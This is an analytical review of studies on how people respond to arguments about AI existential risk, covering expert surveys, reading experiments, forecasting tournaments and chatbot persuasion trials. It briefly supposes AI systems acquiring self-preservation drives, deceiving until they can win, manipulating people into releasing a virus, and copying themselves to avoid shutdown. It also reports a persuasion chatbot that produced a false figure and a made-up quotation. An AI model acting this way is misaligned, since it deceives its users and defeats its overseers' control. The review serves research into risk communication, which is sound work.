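Many of the experts had also evidently reached the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Most didn't recognise it, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. And 43% were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", a standard idea in machine learning, so not knowing a technical term is weak evidence that someone has never considered the subject.

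Field also directly tested the effect of reading by having each participant read one randomly assigned text and then rate the nine statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but no text had a statistically significant effect. One participant criticised a naive extrapolation from a graph, saying that the same method would predict that transistors will eventually be smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics.

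With 87 people remaining at that stage, about 22 for each text, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so it doesn't show that reading is useless. Still, it is the only part of Field's study that could have shown that reading causes concern, and it did not detect an effect.

### The texts that researchers liked

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked 28 authors of papers at leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Taking the three ratings together, they preferred the introductions in this order:

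1. Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" (the introduction and first three posts of a blog series)
2. Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (a talk about the interviews)
3. Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" (NLP is natural-language processing)
4. John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine"
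6. Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment"
7. Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning"
8. Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI"

Gates and Burns noted that the bottom three are popular with effective altruists, the community that has funded much of AI safety research. Their readers preferred technical pieces by fellow machine-learning researchers. In their comments, readers asked for empirical evidence and objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and the focus on existential risk. Steinhardt distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from problems in present systems, from a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. Carlsmith's talk clearly takes the philosophical approach.

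The exact ranking means little. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for how much readers liked the piece and Gates 5.4, and one person who read the results calculated that a gap that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time if the two were equally popular. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, so Carlsmith always came after Steinhardt and may have suffered by comparison. Readers could also see the authors' names, and a machine-learning researcher may well give a respected colleague more credit than a philosopher for the same point. Gates's own talk came second, and the readers knew that Gates was running the study and had yet to pay them, though they seem to have criticised the talk freely.

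A more serious objection is that Gates and Burns measured whether people liked a text but not whether it changed their view of the risk. Critics pointed out that Cotra and Carlsmith argue most directly for existential risk, while Steinhardt's posts hardly argue for it and barely mention alignment. Readers may therefore have disliked the conclusion rather than the style. If so, an article unrelated to the risk could have been rated highest. One critic guessed that a typical researcher would finish Steinhardt's posts and carry on exactly as before. Others thought a gentle introduction might make researchers more receptive months later, but nobody followed up with the 28 readers to find out.

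Field's experiment somewhat supports the critics. Of its four texts, participants found the extract from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" the most plausible and convincing, yet it didn't significantly change their answers. To separate the effect of style from the effect of the conclusion, someone would have to write the same argument for existential risk in an engineering style and a philosophical style, then measure readers' estimates of the risk before and after reading.

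The pilot included only one text resembling a written reply, Schulman's short piece on common arguments, which ranked near the middle. We can infer little from this about how researchers would rate Bengio's essay, which came out two years later and is by an eminent machine-learning researcher but contains few experiments. Researchers who want evidence may now be easier to persuade. Some of Gates's interviewees said they would take an interest in alignment if they saw alignment problems in current systems, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of example they asked for.

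### Newer surveys

Researchers in the survey series behind the 5% median that Bengio cites also estimated when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio, they gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey, and by 2042 in the December 2024 survey. "Too far away to worry about" is therefore harder to defend by citing colleagues than it was when Gates asked. However, the date for automating every occupation was still 2098, so an optimist can cite the question whose wording better supports their view.

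Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at companies. This is a small group of prominent people, so the interviews can't show that researchers in general have become more worried since 2022, but they suggest that some of the informed disagreement is now about the consequences of AI progress. An FAQ that spends its first pages on whether machines can ever be clever would start with a question that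 these 25 had mostly settled, rather than one they disagree about.

Sceptical researchers also have objections that are hard to express on a five-point scale. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (September 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute as saying that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily make a pathogen that killed everyone. He compares making one to building Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse.

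### The objections beside the answers

The table compares researchers' objections with the replies that earlier sections discussed. The percentages come from Field, and the counts from Gates's 97 interviews.

| Researchers' objection | How common | How the replies deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | Well |
| AI will be a tool without goals | 37% | Well |
| We can always switch it off | 35% | Well for ASI, less well for weaker systems |
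| Nobody will give an AI such a bad objective | Among the main reasons in the interviews | Well in newer replies, badly in older ones |
| Normal engineering and testing will fix the problems | Among the main reasons in the interviews | Weakly |
| The claims are speculative or untestable | A recurring complaint in the pilot | Weakly |
| Software can't manage the physical steps | Unknown | Weakly |
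| People aren't perfectly aligned either | Among the main reasons in the interviews | Mostly passed over |
| Misuse or other dangers are worse | 17 (misuse), 11 (other large-scale risks) | Misuse well, the comparison with other dangers hardly at all |
| Somebody else is dealing with it | Many, according to Gates | Mostly passed over |

The replies do best against the objections that are easiest to state. Bengio's answer to the objection that AGI is far away requires only uncertainty about when it will arrive. It doesn't depend on current methods leading to AGI, which only 27% of Field's experts thought possible. The reply to the claim that AI is only a tool is that a system can steer towards a result without feeling anything. Alexander's picture of a bad objective as a typed command is out of date, but the later argument that training can reward behaviour nobody asked for fits how developers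 actually work.

The replies' most important weakness is on testing, because researchers raise it readily and know more about it than most FAQ writers. Alexander warns that a clever AI might behave well until it could win, while Barnett and colleagues expect faults to appear early and be repairable. Events so far fit Alexander's view no better than theirs. A better reply would explain which faults tests would miss and why. Nobody knows how many researchers rely on testing, because Field's nine statements did not cover it.

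Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much cleverer AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory. These methods might make up for an AI's lack of hands, but they don't address Xing's point that making a working virus is hard even for people.

The comparison with people deserves more attention than it gets. Companies cope with dishonest employees because managers, courts and rivals limit the damage one person can do. A reply to researchers who rely on this comparison would have to explain why such limits might fail for AI. Bengio gives part of the explanation when he says that people bargain because neither side can be sure of winning. Another reason is that copies of a model share its faults, so thousands of them may fail in the same way at once, which rarely happens among employees.

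Researchers who think other dangers are worse want the risks compared. Telling them that the risk from AI isn't tiny doesn't settle whether climate change or nuclear war deserves their time more. An FAQ also doesn't usually help someone who accepts the argument but works on computer vision and assumes that governments or AI companies are handling the problem. Gates found that the interviewees who might work on alignment wanted specific problems close to their existing research. Bengio's essay answers thirteen objections but offers no such problems.

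## Opinions measured before and after reading

Gates and Burns asked researchers how much they liked each text, so their results don't show whether any text changed a reader's view of the risk. Scott Alexander had tried to measure that six years earlier with a draft of his FAQ. His experiment appears to be the only direct test of an FAQ on AI risk.

### The FAQ against three essays

In 2016 Alexander asked readers of his blog to read one of five pieces, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk: his FAQ, and essays by Lyle Cantor, Michael Cohen and the blog Wait But Why. The fifth, an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation, served as a control. Alexander hid the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their piece. About 70% said they finished it.

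The main measure in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, chosen in advance, was how concerned people were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. People who read about AI ended up significantly more concerned than the control group, which read an essay on simulations. The four AI texts didn't differ significantly from one another, even though several readers said they preferred the question-and-answer format to ordinary essays. Every group's average ended between 5 and 6, so even the best text beat the control essay by less than a point.

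Alexander also asked how likely people thought the separate steps of the argument were, again on a ten-point scale:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| We invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats us | 6.8 | 7.1 |

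These readers already mostly accepted the strangest-sounding claims, such as that a hostile superintelligence would win. They had more doubts about when human-level AI would arrive and how fast it would improve, and reading hardly changed their view of when it would arrive. Four people gave the maximum score to the claims that human-level AI would arrive this century, that superintelligence would be hostile and that it would defeat us, yet rated their concern at 1 or 2. One commenter guessed that these four thought capable people were already working on the problem, which Gates found to be a common assumption among researchers too.

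An average rise of half a point could mean that half the readers moved by one point, or that one in six moved by three and nobody else moved. Some readers did jump by three points or more. Alexander noticed that his FAQ had produced somewhat fewer of these large jumps than its share, but he didn't treat this as a firm result.

A month later, about two-thirds of the gain remained, and every group that had read about AI was still significantly more concerned than the control group. Cantor's essay lost more of its effect than the others did, which Alexander attributed to noise.

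### Drop-out, politeness and loyal readers

Of the 3,627 people who took the first survey, 1,280 didn't take the second. One commenter wondered whether those people had found the idea off-putting, which would make the lasting effect look larger than it was. Another participant said he had just missed the second survey. The remaining 65% kept about 0.3 points of added concern, so on the pessimistic assumption that everyone who left lost all of theirs, the average over all the original readers would be about 0.2. Drop-out can't explain the first rise of 0.5, because Alexander measured it on the same day.

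Politeness is harder to rule out as an explanation. Alexander worried that people who remembered their first answer would raise it to please him, so he gave the opening questions to only half the participants. The two halves gave similar final answers, but readers could still have been polite without remembering a first answer. A commenter suggested that people are more willing to endorse a claim when they can tell somebody is trying to convince them of it, and asked whether the result would hold if someone "less beloved" ran the study. The control group doesn't remove this problem, because its members could tell that their essay wasn't trying to persuade them about AI. Alexander answered that some of them had written to say they didn't see what the essay had to do with AI risk, but that rather supports the commenter, since it shows they had noticed that it wasn't making a case about AI.

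The sample was also unusual, since only about 2% of participants had never heard of the debate about AI risk and 60% knew it at least fairly well. This could have biased the result in either direction. People who like Alexander's blog may be easy for him to persuade, but many of them had already seen these arguments and made up their minds. The 38% who knew only a little became 0.8 points more concerned, which was not reliably different from the average. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how an FAQ affects readers who know nothing about the debate or who start out hostile.

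### Counterarguments without answers

In 2024, Grace and Young tested their arguments on about 570 Americans in four rounds of polling, with 500 people in the main round. They describe the poll in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave the estimate again.

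In the early results, far more people lowered their estimates than raised them, often while saying that the argument was fairly compelling. This surprised Grace and Young, who think it happened because they had printed unanswered counterarguments under each argument, as in the list AI Impacts published. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly.

A sign test can show how much of this might be luck. It ignores everybody who gave the same answer twice and asks how often a fair coin would split the others at least as unevenly. With counterarguments, 28 people moved and only 7 of them went up, so the chance is

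2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,7)] ÷ 2²⁸ ≈ 0.013

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 28, and the 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction.

| Poll | Raised p(doom) | Lowered it | No change | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments | 7 | 21 | 12 | 1.3% |
| Without (about 500 people) | 20%, about 100 | 15%, about 75 | 65%, about 325 | About 7% |

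In the main poll of 500 people, who saw no counterarguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24% and a median of 11%. That rise is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the result from the 40 people who did see counterarguments is clearer.

Chance would also produce a difference this large between the two splits less than 1% of the time. But Grace and Young compared separate rounds and didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments or not. They also switched how people entered their answers. People using a slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Some of the movement in these polls is therefore imprecision.

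One of the eleven arguments was a fake. It had the same introduction as the others, that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Two real arguments did worse than it at raising estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Either way, a high rating is weak evidence that an argument made anyone more worried. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

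The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people who warn about AI use it constantly. One reader of the results suggested an explanation. The argument included the claim that experts put substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", on human extinction, so somebody who had just answered 11% or 24% would learn that the experts were less worried. People who moved towards 5% may have done so because they found the experts persuasive. Bengio uses the same figure against critics who compare his argument to Pascal's wager. It may well raise the estimate of a researcher who starts at 0.01%, but it is likely to lower that of an ordinary member of the public.

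The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people with conflicting aims using catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI agents with bad goals ranked lower, which is a problem for the written replies because most of them defend arguments of this kind.

### Stating an objection and refuting it

Persuasion researchers call a text that mentions the opposing arguments a two-sided message. In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe combined the experiments that compared such messages with one-sided ones, and found that the result depends on whether the writer answers the opposing arguments. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives his averages as correlations:

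- In 42 studies, messages that refuted the other side were more persuasive than one-sided messages (r = 0.08).
- In 65 studies, messages that mentioned the other side without refuting it were less persuasive than one-sided messages (r = −0.05).

A correlation of 0.08 is a small advantage, roughly equivalent to 54% of people accepting the first kind of message and 46% accepting the other. An earlier review, *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, put the three kinds in the same order, and *Testing a model of message sidedness* found that order again in an experiment with 17 messages.

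The order is better established than the benefit in any particular case. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed all 107 studies together and found an average of almost exactly zero, because the two effects cancel. Their prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should fall 95% of the time, ran from −0.28 to 0.27, so simply mentioning the other side might help or hurt a writer's case much more than the average suggests. They found similar uncertainty for nearly all of the 30 choices they examined, including humour, vivid language and storytelling. Specifying the audience or the kind of message rarely removed it.

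The AI Impacts result fits the pattern for unanswered objections, but it is much larger than a correlation of −0.05 would suggest. Some of it was probably luck in a group of 40. The reader who explained the expert result also suggested that Grace and Young follow each counterargument with a response. That would turn their list into a written reply, which, going by O'Keefe's averages, should do a little better than the arguments alone.

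An experiment needs about 600 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage as small as 0.08, and Alexander had roughly 725. If the FAQ's format had the usual advantage over the essays, he would probably have detected it. But the essays weren't purely one-sided. Cantor's, for instance, also raised and answered common objections, so the comparison was partly between different ways of answering objections.

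Cantor's essay also shows how answering an objection can annoy someone who doesn't hold it. He assumed his readers would expect a clever AI to realise that making paperclips is pointless, and asked them why they thought so. One reader, who had grown up on science fiction and had never thought this, felt he was talking down to her and stopped reading there. Cantor replied that most readers do think it, and that it is the main obstacle to persuading them. He may be right about most readers, but anyone who reads a twenty-question FAQ will read answers to objections they never had.

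Research on science denial has tested rebuttal more directly. In experiments where a speaker attacked vaccination, the audience became less favourable to it, most of all when nobody replied. Presenting the facts reduced this effect, as did exposing the speaker's method, such as demanding that a vaccine be 100% safe when no medicine is. Doing both helped no more than doing one. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* suggests that a hostile tone also matters little.

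These results give some reason to think that safety researchers were wrong to ignore Andreessen, since many of his readers would have seen only his side. But the results apply imperfectly to AI. Vaccine defenders could point to settled evidence, while the steps of the argument for existential risk remain largely unproven, so a writer who treats a serious optimist as a science denier would be claiming a consensus that doesn't exist.

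This research predicts that the written replies will gain modestly from answering objections, though the gain probably depends on the answers being good. Readers may react to a forceful objection with a weak answer as though it had no answer. Persuasion studies also find that argument quality matters more when people examine a message carefully. AI researchers are likely to examine arguments about AI carefully, and the replies are weakest in answering their confidence in normal engineering and testing. A list of unanswered counterarguments may still serve readers better than a one-sided essay, even if it lowers their estimates, because the counterarguments may be right.

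Of these studies, only Field's survey of 111 AI experts measured researchers' opinions before and after reading. None of the texts had a significant effect.

### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares presented the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, to about 180 people at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after, so the speaker was also one of the researchers.

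*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people whose responses could be matched. Of these, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the 35 people who changed their answers would occur about once in 8,500 tries, so something about the evening changed people's answers. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people had to choose one of seven ranges, and the median moved from one range to the next. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose by about six points.

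| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | None | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | None | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their opinions most, which Alexander's experiment could not establish because it included so few of them. The result for self-described experts comes from only two people, but Soares and Kestin suggest that these experts may have been better able to weigh Kestin's counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

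Several things could have inflated the rise. People who had just spent an hour listening to Soares may have felt pressure to agree, although they answered anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate falls from 33% to 22%. The study also had no comparison group that heard a talk on another subject or by an optimist.

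The event resembled a two-sided message with refutation, since Soares could answer each objection as Kestin raised it. A text can answer only the objections its writer expects, and a reader can't press the writer when an answer misses the point. The result is encouraging for people who want to persuade newcomers in person, but it can't show that the book or its online supplement would have the same effect.

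### News stories, short articles and campaign messages

Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants to raise public awareness of such risks. In each survey, 50 American or Dutch participants read a news article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Across all 500, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles.

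The rise of 6.8 points is about five times what Grace and Young found, and the difference could be real, since a good video is more vivid than a paragraph of argument. But Georgiadis had no control group, so the 6.8 points include any rise that would have come from asking people the same question before and after any material about AI. She also found that, on average, 40% of participants ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction afterwards, or mentioned it for the first time, but anybody who has just watched a video about AI will find it easier to think of AI. One reader of the results warned that the survey company's participants are unusually liberal and educated, and that Georgiadis should weight the sample before generalising.

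In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. These figures look much higher than those from longer texts, which is a reason for caution. In the AI Impacts polls, two-thirds of people didn't change their answer.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Of the six themes covered, jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk ranked last. The campaigners think existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that nobody has experienced.

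The poll can't test those explanations. It also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, because respondents had to pick a worst message even if all four convinced them. It shows that a campaigner with room for only one sentence should probably talk about jobs, but it offers little help with writing an answer to Bengio's sceptics.

Focus groups held in July and August 2026 suggest that describing an actual attack might make the more distant danger believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts they listened to. The first script said that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script instead described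 the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk now seemed plausible to them.

This matches researchers' complaint that they want evidence from real systems, and it fits with the AI Impacts polls, where expert opinion did poorly. But focus groups are small, and the consultants changed other things between the rounds. They replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them, and they admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood. So the story may not account for all of the improvement.

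They also tested an optimistic script, and participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy or its picture of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. Optimists have some reason to doubt this result, because the testers were looking for a good case for regulation and used the script as the "opposition". A sceptic of AI risk might have chosen better arguments for the script, just as they might choose better questions for an FAQ.

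Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, including compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Writers who want those policies may not need to change anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

### Chatbots that answer back

Unlike an FAQ, a chatbot can ask what a person believes and respond to those beliefs. In experiments with more than 2,000 people, conversations with a chatbot weakened belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 20%, and the change lasted at least two months, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*.

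It is less clear that the conversation matters more than the content. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covers 789 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Those who had a five-turn exchange with a chatbot ended up with beliefs 0.38 standard deviations weaker than those who read a fact sheet or chatted about something irrelevant. But *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomised trials on divisive political topics in which chatbots did about as well as static text and as people paid to persuade. The effects lasted a month.

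Conversation may help most when people hold the same belief for very different reasons. If so, it should help with optimist objections, since Gates's interviewees rejected the same argument for different reasons. Some trusted testing, while others trusted human supervision or the ordinary progress of engineering. A chatbot could address only the reason a particular reader has, whereas an FAQ has to answer all three.

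People worried about AI have built a chatbot that answers a visitor's reasons for thinking that AI won't kill everyone, then asks how far it changed their mind. These ratings are poor evidence, because only people who choose to give one are counted, and at least one rating of zero came from somebody who was already convinced. A critic also found that the chatbot had produced a false survey figure and a made-up quotation. Its creators replied that it rarely discusses surveys and mostly gives sound arguments.

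That exchange raises the question of whether persuading people shows that an argument is good. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed was as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. The standard version had similar results. People rated the chatbot that misled them more highly than the one that corrected them. So a chatbot could change many optimists' minds without showing that they had been wrong, and another could change them back.

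In the same experiments, the chatbot became much worse at spreading conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. Somebody could therefore give two chatbots that instruction, have one argue for concern about existential risk and the other for optimism, and see which changed more minds. The result would still be imperfect evidence about AI, because much of the dispute concerns forecasts that nobody can check yet.

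The newest randomised studies show other ways to improve on the studies of replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Both were compared with a chatbot discussing a neutral subject. This design would reduce the politeness problem in Alexander's experiment, since nobody would be trying to please a favourite author. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people read one of several packets of articles, including a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks, which is used to check that a single reading session can shift opinions at all.

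Researchers could also measure what people do after reading. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour, and notes that in other fields changes in attitude don't always bring matching changes in behaviour. A few researchers told Gates that an interview had led them to do something new at work, but otherwise nobody seems to have checked whether readers of these arguments went on to act differently.

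## Forecasters and public figures who did or did not change their minds

Most people in those experiments spent only minutes with an argument. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people to argue about AI for weeks or months with others who strongly disagreed, and hardly anybody changed their mind.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events up to two years ahead. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. According to the call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, participants would need to spend at least three hours a week on it for 12 to 16 weeks and would receive $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement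 and accuracy.

Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and the organisers paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded other people. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the organisers also rewarded people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
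|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same, among those who also answered a later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The last three rows show how much of the disagreement was about timing. Among people who answered the later survey, the experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to six when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, and to a little over two with another century for things to go wrong. The comparison is rough because the later survey worded extinction slightly differently.

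The two groups also agreed more about what to do than their percentages suggest. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because no one could soon embarrass them about a forecast for 2100. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

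That overestimate may also have a social explanation. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people whose friends all worry about AI will probably overestimate how common that worry is.

Some participants blamed the format. One thought a comment thread was the wrong place to discuss such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by the time they came. According to a reader of the results, about half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

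The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most of his colleagues, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. He made progress with one person, who found it mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. This is a rare recorded case of reading that removed an objection, but McCluskey guessed that the man had other objections they never reached.

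The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI. On four tests of AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%.

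The experts' better record on AI is a stronger reason to trust them about the pace of progress than about extinction, because most of the gap in risk estimates remained when everyone assumed that AGI would arrive. Accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some critics thought the participants had argued too little to understand one another. To test this, the institute spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 running an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find what would settle the dispute. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers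 and other well-informed researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study and has funded much of AI safety research, had recommended some of them.

Participants earned an hourly rate for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a blog series about AI by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with experts worried about AI. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

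Their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 changed as follows:

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they barely moved. Five raised their estimates after thinking again, four lowered them, and one raised an estimate just to correct a typo.

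Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics were responsible for little of the change. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. One had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without destroying humanity, and one gave no reason.

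That answer about a takeover shows how narrow the question was. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world in which AI permanently rules billions of people wouldn't count. Estimates of existential risk in the broader sense would be higher, perhaps on both sides.

Both groups could summarise their opponents' best arguments accurately. For the other side, the sceptics listed fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless. The concerned group listed the number of things that would all have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of evidence from real systems. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that there was no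 evidence that a thousand hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

The result is evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments. But these sceptics were unusually hard to persuade, because the organisers chose people who still had low estimates after months in the tournament. Soares's audience at Harvard, by contrast, included newcomers who changed their estimates after an hour.

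Researchers in other fields also rarely settle their disputes this way. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify.

### What would have changed their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that might change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them, estimating how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

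One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The effect is small partly because a person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates:

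p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

Here c is the chance that the event happens, p₁ is the estimate if it does, and p₀ is the estimate if it doesn't. Karger said that the sceptics gave METR's finding a chance of about 1% and would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if it happened. So p₀ is about 0.09%, which means that a sceptic with these numbers would barely change their estimate if the event didn't happen, an outcome they consider about 99% likely.

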